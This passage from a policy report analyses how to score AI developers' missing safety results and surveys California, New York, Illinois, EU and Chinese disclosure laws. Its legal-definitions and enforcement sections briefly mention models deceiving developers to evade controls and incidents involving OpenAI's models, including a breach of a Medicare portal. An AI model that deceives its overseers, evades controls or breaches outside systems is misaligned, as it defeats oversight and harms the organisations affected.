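| Fill them with an estimate | *cx* + (1 − *c*)*g* | 0.56 | 0.41 |
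| Report bounds | *cx* to *cx* + (1 − *c*) | 0.54 to 0.64 | 0.27 to 0.97 |
| Report score and coverage separately | *x* and *c* | 0.60, 90% covered | 0.90, 30% covered |

Every rule that produces a single number relies on an estimate of the missing results, whether or not the assessor states it. Counting gaps as zero assumes that every missing item would score 0. Leaving them out gives the same result as filling them with the developer's published average, so an assessor who ignores B's seven missing items in effect assumes they would average 0.9.

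If the assessor uses the same estimate for both developers' missing items, A ranks ahead of B when the estimate is below 0.45 and behind B when it is above. The bounds need no estimate. They show that B is certainly behind A if its seven unpublished items average less than 0.39, and certainly ahead if they average more than 0.53. Between those two averages, the order depends on the score of A's one missing item.

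Reporting the average and the coverage side by side also avoids guessing, but readers have to combine the two themselves. A reader in a hurry may remember B's 0.90 average and forget its 30% coverage.

### When an assessor can ignore the gaps

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. In *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, van Buuren explains the resulting categories with the example of a weighing scale. If the scale's batteries run out, the failures are unrelated to the objects being weighed, and the data are missing completely at random. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, the data are missing at random as long as the analyst knows the surface and the failures on each type of surface are random. But if the scale fails more often on heavy objects, the data are missing not at random, and the average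 of the recorded weights is too low.

A developer might omit a safety result by mistake, because the subject is difficult, whatever the score, or because of what the result shows. Most models do worse on difficult subjects, as Tong and colleagues found, so a developer that skips them would publish an average that is too high. An assessor could correct for this by estimating each missing item from other developers' results on the same subject. The correction fails if developers withhold results because of what they show, since the published results on each subject would then be the better ones.

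What developers leave out probably depends partly on their results. Companies see their results before deciding what to publish, and in experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin, senders who could do the same withheld unfavourable results. Companies can also have a responsible reason to withhold such results. If a company finds that its model gives real help with a pathogen, it has good reason to keep the details private, but it can freely report that it found nothing.

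Some information is missing only because of local custom, but outsiders can't tell whether the cause is custom or concealment. For gaps like these, van Buuren recommends finding more data about their causes, or running what-if analyses to see how much the conclusion changes under different assumptions.

### The case for bounds

Economists have studied this problem systematically since the 1990s under the name of partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that the missing-at-random assumption is rarely credible outside ideal experiments. An analyst who doesn't know why data are missing should therefore start with bounds. In the scoring example, the reasoning takes one line:

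true score = *c* × (average of published items) + (1 − *c*) × (average of unpublished items)

Only the last average is unknown. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives the two bounds, and the distance between them is 1 − *c*, the share of missing items. Adding items to the assessment doesn't narrow this range if the published share stays the same. If the assessment had 1,000 items and B published 30% of them, its range would still be 0.70 wide.

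Manski answers the usual complaint that such ranges are too wide to use by arguing that a wide range is an accurate report of how little the data show. An analyst can narrow the range by adding assumptions, but stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, a principle Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similar worst-case calculation in 1954 for surveys that some people had not answered, but Cochran later played the idea down because the possible errors were so large.

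Some assumptions are too weak to produce a full estimate but are still useful. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give the example of American election polls, which commonly have response rates below 2%. Bounds without assumptions would be nearly worthless at that rate, but an analyst can assume a limit on how far the people who didn't answer differ from those who did.

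The same approach shows how much the comparison of A and B depends on the difference the assessor allows between published and unpublished results. If the assessor assumes that each developer's unpublished items average within 0.3 of its published ones, A's range narrows to 0.57 to 0.63 and B's to 0.69 to 0.97, which puts B first. If the assessor allows a difference of 0.5, the ranges overlap again. The 0.3 limit rules out the case that matters most, in which B published three good results and hid seven poor ones.

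A suspicious assessor might prefer to assume only that unpublished items are, on average, no better than published ones. This gives 0.54 to 0.60 for A and 0.27 to 0.90 for B. The ranges overlap, so the assessor still can't rank A and B, but the assumption is much easier to defend.

Outside tests narrow the range without any assumption about the developer's motives. If a laboratory tests three of B's missing items and their scores average 0.3, B's range shrinks to between 0.36 and 0.76.

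### What each rule rewards

Developers learn how assessors score them and may change what they publish. Suppose a developer has an unpublished result, *v*, for one of the ten items.

If the assessor leaves gaps out of the average, publishing a result raises the developer's score only when *v* is above its current average. B would lower its score from 0.90 to 0.875 by publishing a good result of 0.8. A developer that cares only about its score does best by publishing only its best result.

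Counting gaps as zero removes this incentive, because publishing a result of *v* adds *v*/10 to the score and never lowers it. But developers then get the smallest reward for running the tests most likely to reveal a serious problem. A model that gets 0 on a test scores the same as one that never took it. If the developer expects a result of 0.1, running the test would add 0.01 to the score, but the developer would have to pay for it and might get bad press.

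If the assessor fills gaps with an estimate, the developer has a reason to hide any result worse than that estimate. With an estimate of 0.2, only the worst results, those below 0.2, are worth hiding, but with an industry average of 0.5, any result below 0.5 would be worth hiding.

When an assessor reports bounds, publishing a score of *v* raises the lower bound by *v*/10 and reduces the upper bound by (1 − *v*)/10. If a developer's customers look at the lower bound, the developer has the same incentives as when missing scores count as zero. If they look at the upper bound, the developer gains nothing by publishing. The assessor should therefore say which bound a decision will depend on.

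Awarding points for publishing is one way to make failing a test better than skipping it. Suppose each published item earns half a point for being public and up to another half for its result. A then scores 0.72 and B about 0.29. But a developer that publishes ten complete failures scores 0.50, more than B. Its candour deserves credit, but a customer who read the 0.50 as a safety rating would be badly misled.

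### How other fields treat non-disclosure

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which investors use to compare companies, have the same problem. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG, 2026) covers more than 17,000 companies and mostly enters zero when it finds no public answer to a yes-or-no question. A company that has a water-efficiency policy but never published it scores the same as one with no policy. LSEG leaves out questions irrelevant to a company's industry and gives more weight to subjects that matter more in that industry.

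LSEG then ranks companies against their peers, which can reduce the penalty for not disclosing. Its formula takes the number of companies with a worse value, adds half the number with the same value, and divides by the number of companies with a value. Suppose 95 of 100 companies disclose nothing on a yes-or-no item and the other five answer "yes". Each of the 95 gets 0.475 for the item. As an overall score, 0.475 would earn a C+, which LSEG describes as satisfactory. A relative ranking of AI developers could be just as lenient in a country where almost none of them publish.

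LSEG's *ESG Scores and ESG Scores Plus scoring methodology* (2026) describes a newer system that also gives zero for missing data, but awards separate points for disclosure and performance on some subjects. A company gets one point for reporting how much of its business has certified health and safety management, and another if the figure is 100%. LSEG also caps a company's score on a theme at 3 out of 5 unless it meets key requirements. A similar cap could stop an AI developer from making up for a missing biology test with good results on privacy.

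For questions that do not require public disclosure, LSEG's rival S&P Global models the missing score but withholds the points for transparency (S&P Global, 2023). Investors can switch the modelled values on and off, according to S&P Global's user guide, *ESG Scores*. S&P Global (2025) reports its own rating as 69 without modelling and 70 with it. The estimates hardly matter for a company that answers S&P's questionnaire, but for one that discloses little, an investor could use the gap between the two figures to see how much of the rating depends on estimates.

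CDP, a non-profit that asks companies for environmental data, used to give an F to companies that gave no answer or too little information. Insurance Journal's *‘Far Too Many’ Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows* (2022) reports that more than 29,500 companies, worth at least $24.5 trillion, received this grade. The prospect of an F evidently did not persuade them to disclose enough, although more companies might have stayed silent without it. For 2026, CDP marks such companies "Did not disclose". The new label is clearer, since an F could also suggest that CDP had looked at a company's emissions and found them terrible. CDP says that even its ordinary scores reflect the quality and maturity of disclosure, not absolute environmental performance.

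BSI, a standards and consulting body, warns companies that answering "unknown" can cap their CDP score, and advises them to give an estimate with a clear method instead. A good estimate is more useful than a blank, but a penalty for admitting ignorance also encourages weak estimates. A similar penalty in an AI assessment might lead to hasty tests that technically fill the gap.

Medicine provides the best evidence of what happens when reviewers ignore missing results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared journal articles with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records of 74 trials. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they published three as negative, published 11 in a way that made them look positive, and left 22 unpublished. A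 doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged only 51% positive.

These numbers allow a check of the scoring rules against a known answer. Suppose the 51 published trials had all been reported accurately, with 37 positive. Leaving out the 23 unpublished trials gives a success rate of 73%, counting them as failures gives 50%, and the bounds are 50% and 81%. Counting them as failures comes closest to the truth because all but one had disappointing results. But taking the 11 misleading articles at face value moves the bounds to 65% and 96%, which exclude the true figure, because the bounds allow only for missing results and not for misleading ones.

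Medical reviewers often use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of a body of evidence separately from the size of the effect. Reviewers who suspect that researchers have withheld trials can lower the certainty rating without inventing the missing results. This is close to reporting the score and the coverage separately. Unlike assessors of AI, medical reviewers can use trial registries and regulators' files to find out which studies researchers started.

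European chemicals law penalises missing data much more heavily. The slogan of REACH, the EU's main law on chemical safety, is "no data, no market". Companies must submit a dossier of safety information to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) to gain access to the EU market (Food Packaging Forum, 2021). Over five years, the information companies provided under this rule helped ECHA add 71 chemicals to the EU's list of harmonised hazard classifications.

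It has also produced many poor dossiers. Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017) reports that about 91% of the dossiers ECHA evaluated in 2016 lacked crucial information. In 2025 the agency made 214 checks, sent 208 requests for more data, and found 70% of the 241 replies sufficient, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026). ChemLinked's *ECHA Updates REACH Evaluation Statistics in 2025* (2026) notes that ECHA looked for dossiers with potential gaps, so these rates overstate the problem across all dossiers. Still, a company can evidently satisfy a demand for a document without supplying adequate evidence.

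The timing of checks matters too. Inspectors in Europe made 2,603 targeted checks on imports, and Textination's *ECHA* reports that one in three substances in the mixtures they checked had no registration. When inspectors caught non-compliant products before release onto the market, authorities refused or required corrections to almost all of them, according to EU Transition Pathways. A check after an open-weight model's release comes too late for either remedy. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) also lists late dossier updates among the law's remaining weaknesses, and AI developers change their products far more often than chemical companies do.

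### Matching the rule to the use

A transparency score should count unpublished items as zero, whatever the reason, because it measures what has been published. It should exclude only items that don't apply.

For a safety score, the assessor should report the bounds and the coverage. A single figure for B would mislead readers, because 0.27 would imply that somebody had found it unsafe and 0.90 that somebody had checked, and neither is true. If a publisher insists on ranking developers, it can rank only those whose ranges don't overlap and put the others in a shared group. A and B would be in the same group despite their very different records, which is frustrating but accurate because their ranges overlap.

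A buyer has to choose even when the ranges overlap. Manski describes two rules for choosing without assigning probabilities. Under the maximin rule, the buyer picks the option with the best worst case, which is A, since 0.54 is higher than 0.27. Under the minimax-regret rule, the buyer picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall relative to the other. A could score up to 0.43 lower than B, if A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.97. B could score up to 0.37 lower than A, if B scores 0.27 and A scores 0.64, so the buyer picks B.

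Maximin and minimax regret disagree because minimax regret treats a missed chance of great safety as a loss. That makes sense if each extra 0.1 of safety is worth the same to the buyer. If a score below 0.5 could mean a disaster, B's lowest possible scores should matter much more to the buyer, and maximin is the better rule.

Manski also shows that a planner who can divide people between two treatments could minimise regret by using both. For medical treatments, dividing people limits the damage from a wrong choice. The same formula would give B about 54% of the buyer's work. But a business that runs two AI models is exposed to the faults of both, so splitting its work could make at least one security breach more likely.

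A real buyer also has better options than the public score. The buyer can ask B for the missing results under a confidentiality agreement and ignore items that don't matter for the purchase. If B's three published items are the only ones relevant to a translation service, coverage for that purchase is 100%, and B is the better choice.

Deployment decisions need a different scoring method, because an average lets good results make up for dangerous ones. A model could score 0.9 overall with a zero on biological weapons. A regulator, or a company's own release committee, should require an adequate result on every critical item. A missing result on one of these items has the same effect as a failed one, since neither gives a reason to approve. The committee can still record the two differently to show whether the model needs to be fixed or tested.

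### Who should carry the burden of proof?

Treating a missing critical item as a reason to refuse puts the burden of proof on the developer. The main argument for this is practical, since the developer can test a closed model with its safeguards off, knows what it has already tried, and decides when to release. If outsiders had to prove danger first, they would often need evidence that only the developer can supply, and a developer could keep its model on the market by publishing nothing. The developer also profits from a release that may harm other people.

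One objection is that most undocumented models may be harmless, so the rule would produce many false alarms. If 10 out of 100 undocumented models were dangerous (an invented figure), refusing all 100 would block 90 harmless ones. Permanent refusal would then be worthwhile only if a dangerous release did more than nine times as much harm as a harmless one did good.

But a developer can end the refusal by testing its model. If testing takes one month out of a model's twelve months on the market, each harmless model loses a twelfth of its benefit. The rule is then worthwhile if the harm from a dangerous release is more than three-quarters of the benefit from a harmless one. This calculation ignores the cost of the tests and assumes that they catch every dangerous model, so the real threshold would be higher. Even so, the length of the delay matters as much as the number of false alarms. If a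 regulator took a year to read the results, most of the original objection would apply again.

Small developers, such as university laboratories, have a stronger complaint because they can't spread the cost of experts and private tests over millions of customers, as large companies can. Strict requirements could leave the market to a few rich companies. REACH lets companies that register the same substance submit data jointly, which reduces the cost for each, and AI developers could similarly share tests or accept results from a public institute. ChemLinked reports that almost all of 13 dossiers from companies that had opted out of joint submissions were non-compliant. The sample is tiny, and these companies may have opted out for reasons that also made their dossiers worse, but the result doesn't support the expectation that small firms can manage alone.

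The burden can also be limited to models that are close to a dangerous level of ability. A developer could use a few inexpensive tests to show that its small translation model is far below that level, and skip the rest.

Developers of open-weight models can argue that they give outsiders more to work with than closed developers do. An assessment that accepted only the developer's own documents would treat them unfairly. If a competent laboratory has tested the downloaded model, the assessment should accept its results in place of the missing documents. Evidence is still needed before the weights are released, because later evidence can't prevent the release.

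The most basic objection is that no finite set of tests can prove a model safe, so no developer could meet a burden of literally proving safety. Regulators in other fields avoid this problem by asking for specified evidence. REACH, for example, requires data on particular properties of a chemical, not proof that it will never hurt anyone. An AI developer could likewise be required to show that a test team with a stated budget failed to reach a stated level of performance.

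This reply has a weakness, because a model can meet the standard and still be dangerous. ECHA's many inadequate dossiers also show that someone has to check the quality of the evidence, not just whether it exists. On balance, the case for putting the burden on developers is convincing for the few items where failure could be catastrophic or irreversible, provided someone can review the results quickly. For the other items, publishing the bounds and letting customers decide does less harm.

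### A scoring sheet

A sheet can serve all of these uses if it records why each item has no result. The sheet below has five possible entries. The safety column gives the lowest and highest values the item could contribute, and the last column applies only to critical items.

| Entry | When to use it | Transparency | Safety | Permission to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested and passed | There is a usable result for this version, and it meets a threshold set in advance | 1 | The result | Allow |
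| Tested and failed | There is a usable result for this version, and it misses the threshold | 1 | The result | Refuse until repaired and retested |
| Stated as not tested | The developer says that it did not run the test | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | Refuse until tested |
| Unknown | There is no usable result and no such statement | 0 | 0 to 1 | Refuse until the developer answers |
| Not applicable | The harm cannot arise from this system | Leave out | Leave out | Ignore |

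The choice of half a point for admitting that a test did not take place is a judgement, since any value between 0 and 1 would score the admission above silence and below a published result. The assessor should use a result from an outside laboratory for the safety score but give the developer no transparency points for it. "Unknown" also covers results that the developer has withheld and results for a different version of the system, and the assessor should note which applies.

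"Not applicable" needs the most care because it removes an item from the total. Assessors should use it only when the harm cannot arise. For example, nobody can monitor accounts on a private copy of an open-weight model, but people can still misuse that copy, so monitoring counts as a failed safeguard even though it is impossible. Protection against theft of the weights is not applicable once the weights are public.

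Suppose an assessor asks B about its seven missing items. B makes a text-only model, so an item on generating abusive images does not apply. B says it never tested two others and gives no answer on the remaining four. The assessment now has nine items. B's coverage is 33%, its bounds are 0.30 and 0.97, and its transparency score is 0.44.

B then runs the two tests and publishes the results. With a pass mark of 0.5, it passes one with 0.6 and fails the other with 0.1. If the assessor had left gaps out, publishing these results would have lowered B's score from 0.90 to 0.68. On the sheet, B's coverage instead rises to 56% and its transparency score to 0.56, while its bounds narrow to 0.38 and 0.82. If the failed item is critical, B still cannot release the model, but it now knows what to repair.

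## What must developers disclose by law, and which systems fall outside?

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American state law to require developers of the largest AI models to publish safety information. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires annual audits. In the European Union, developers give most of their safety evidence to a regulator and publish much less. China requires companies to register many of the AI services they offer to the public. A developer can comply with every law that applies to it without telling an assessor how it got its results.

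### The American state laws

SB 53 covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The definition depends on the amount of computation, not on what a model can do. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, including that of affiliated companies, in the previous calendar year.

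A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The developer chooses the thresholds and the tests. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

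The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and anything else the developer did under its framework. A system card with these summaries is enough. Developers with less revenue have to publish only seven basic items, none of which concerns safety tests: a web address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions.

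Other documents go only to officials. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All developers of covered models must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. All these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident faces no penalty under the act.

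Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law, which began as a stronger bill, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) copies California's thresholds and most of its publication duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will publish a list of registrants, so an assessor will be able to see which companies accept that they are covered. The office may add its own publication requirements, so New York could require more detail without passing another law.

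Illinois was the third state to act and the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

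The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed text, sets out how the audits would work. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

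The audit would fix a weakness in the other two laws, under which nobody outside the company routinely checks the summaries. But it covers compliance with the law, including whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

### Europe and China

The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the European market, wherever the company has its headquarters. Under Article 53, developers must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation unless the model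 poses what the act calls systemic risk.

The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate models below that line. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The act does not require them to publish the safety results.

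A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the act. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter write a safety framework and send the AI Office a Model Report on each covered model, normally before release. The report covers the risk assessment and the evaluations behind it. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the company can remove sensitive details. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the act, but the AI Office may receive their evidence in a different form.

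China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. The authorities publish the names of registered services but not the assessments. Since September 2025, separate rules have also required visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content. The labels provide no evidence about whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and, as SemiAnalysis pointed out, China's binding rules do not require companies to test for such abilities.

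| Law | Who is covered | What the public gets | What only officials get | Timing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million revenue | Framework and transparency report | Internal-use summaries; incident reports | Report by release day; incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same, for models with a link to New York | Same, plus a list of registered developers | Same | Report by release day; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
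| Illinois SB 315, engrossed version | Same thresholds | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Same | Framework and audits from 2028; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market; full duties above 10²⁵ operations | Training summary; sometimes a summary of the risk report | Technical documentation; Model Report; incident reports | Model Report normally before release; incidents within 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
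| China's generative AI and labelling rules | Public services in mainland China | Content labels; names of registered services | Security assessment; algorithm filing | Registration normally before launch | Correction orders and suspension of the service |

### A closed American flagship

A large American company that sells its best model in California and Europe has more duties than any other kind of developer. It must publish its transparency report by release day, so a delay like Google's three weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break California law if the model's training passed 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI also could no longer exempt a model just by saying it is not at the frontier, as it said of GPT-4.1, because whether the requirement applies depends on training compute. Outsiders usually can't see that figure.

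The resulting document may still contain little detail. A company might write only that it assessed the model's hacking ability, that the model stayed below the company's threshold, and that an outside firm took part. This may satisfy the requirement for a summary, even though it omits how the testers elicited the model's abilities. The AI Office would probably see much more in the company's Model Report.

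The company must publish again for a "substantially modified" model, and its own framework describes how it decides which changes qualify. A variant like GPT-5.4 Pro apparently uses its extra computing power to answer questions, which adds nothing to the training total. The company could argue that it has not modified the model. If that argument succeeds, it would not have to publish a separate report for the strongest version it sells.

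### A Chinese open-weight model on American servers

An American cloud company that only hosts a Chinese model and sells access to it has nothing to publish under the state laws, because they place their duties on whoever trained the model. A company that uses a small amount of computing power to train the model further would probably fall outside SB 53 too. The law counts both the original training and later modifications towards a model's total computing power, but it defines a developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use".

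The Chinese developer may also fall outside these laws, because its model may not have used enough computing power. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token) times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. Newer models are larger, but an assessor can make this calculation only if the developer publishes both numbers.

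If a Chinese model passed 10²⁶ operations, New York's law would apply to it when it was "operating in whole or in part" in the state, which could include a copy on a New York server. The developer in China would still have to meet the law's requirements. Alibaba, for example, could count as a large developer because its revenue is far above $500 million. New York's attorney general could sue such a developer, but might struggle to collect a penalty from one with no American office or assets.

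European law covers foreign developers more explicitly. A non-European company whose model poses systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, even if the model is open-source. The Commission can restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the market, but it can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. China's measures don't apply to a service outside mainland China, so they don't help American customers either. The American host can therefore sell the model without any of these laws requiring anyone to publish a safety result.

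### A model used only by its developer

The American laws require a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. A model that only the company's staff use needs no report, however capable it is. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so that model needs no report as long as only staff use it.

Large developers still have to describe in their frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use, and California receives summaries of any assessments they make. The public gets neither the summaries nor the names of the models. An early version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish these assessments, but legislators made them confidential, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Confidentiality can protect sensitive details, but the law doesn't require even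 a list of models with assessment dates.

What counts as deployment is also unclear. Giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. Musk's plan to give Grok 4.8 to a limited group of users during training might fit that exception if their main role is testing, but probably would not if they are ordinary customers with early access.

Similarly, a recital to the EU AI Act excludes purely internal uses of a model that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses an internal model to run a service for customers might therefore be covered, while one that uses it to write research code probably isn't.

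Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Another late amendment excluded contractors. Researchers whose jobs don't involve managing these risks get less protection from this law, even if they are the first to see a problem. Older whistleblower laws may cover them.

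### Gaps in the definitions

A compute threshold is easy to write into law, but it misses models that gain dangerous abilities while staying below it. Better training methods let developers get the same ability from less computing power. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, and the SB 53 definition doesn't mention the computing power behind the larger model. California's legislature recognised part of this problem when it found that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

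The revenue threshold applies to the previous calendar year's revenue. A start-up that earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028. If it releases a model in mid-2027 that used more than 10²⁶ operations, it can comply with California law by publishing the seven basic items. A research company with billions from investors and no sales could stay below the threshold indefinitely.

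The laws also limit what a report must cover. In all three states, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with certain weapons, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Helping a human hacker who directs each step doesn't clearly fit, and everyday failures such as leaking a customer's data don't fit. Even a complete transparency report may therefore cover little of an assessment with a wider scope.

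Critical safety incidents are defined even more narrowly. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Deception by a model is the only category that doesn't require actual harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. These limits help explain why Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face breach arguably fell outside the reporting rules. If OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal had qualified, California's 15-day reporting limit would have expired by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI told the Australian agency.

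Even when an incident qualifies, the public may learn little about it. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymous, combined figures. A reader might learn that there were four incidents in a year, but not which models were involved. These figures would help estimate how common incidents are across the industry, but would be nearly useless for scoring a particular system.

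Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An assessor then at least knows that the information exists. But the developer first decides what is secret, and a description such as "evaluation methods, removed for security" could refer to either dangerous instructions or an embarrassingly weak test. Illinois auditors will be able to tell which, but under the engrossed bill the developer may redact even the copy of the audit report that it gives to state officials.

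### Enforcement so far

Fortune reported in February 2026 on an early public accusation under SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as High risk for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods.

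The accusation is unproven, and OpenAI's reading may be right. But the dispute exposes a weakness in a law that holds companies to their own promises. The attorney general will find it harder to enforce a vague framework than a precise one. SB 53 punishes materially false or misleading statements, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

California's larger case against OpenAI came from the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena on the company in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His department also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. OpenAI responded that it had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published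 its findings, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

On 16 November, Bonta sued the company. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A court has yet to decide these allegations.

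Claims of this kind don't depend on SB 53's compute threshold or its definition of an incident, so they may be useful where the newer law has gaps. They could also bring internal test records into court, where some might become public. But a trial would take too long to help an assessor who needs to judge a model this month.

The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can formally demand documents and information, and fine a company that refuses or gives incomplete or misleading answers. It can also evaluate a model itself, through access to the source code if necessary. These powers are much stronger than California's. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million, while the maximum for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. But the company's answers go to the Commission, so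 even vigorous enforcement may add little to the public record.

### The voluntary promises

Before these laws existed, companies made several public promises, the earliest of them to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept those commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies got zero. Because the study relied on public evidence, its scores reflect transparency more than safety.

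The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check, because companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, according to METR. Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, still had none in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence. The promises probably had some effect, since frameworks were rare before 2024, but signatories that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

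The newest promise is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed at a meeting with President Trump. CBS News describes it as a voluntary statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that it also covers an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could make a company safer without giving outsiders any new evidence. All six companies are American, so the accord does not cover the Chinese models with the least documentation.

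The state laws can make some voluntary promises legally enforceable. A large developer that breaks the framework it published under SB 53 can be penalized. A company might respond by weakening its framework, but the public could then see the change and the company's stated reasons for it.

### The argument over mandatory disclosure

Supporters of SB 53 argued that voluntary reporting had become common but remained uneven. The legislature found that major developers already published frameworks, but that some were not reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Anthropic supported the bill, along with labour, civil society and AI safety groups. Developers that already publish have a commercial reason to support such a law, because it imposes similar costs on competitors that don't. This is a reason to discount Anthropic's endorsement a little, though it doesn't make the argument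 wrong.

State leaders have also argued that they must act because the federal government has not. Hochul said New York's law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The Daily Herald reported that Pritzker accused Congress and the president of leaving the industry unregulated to benefit special interests.

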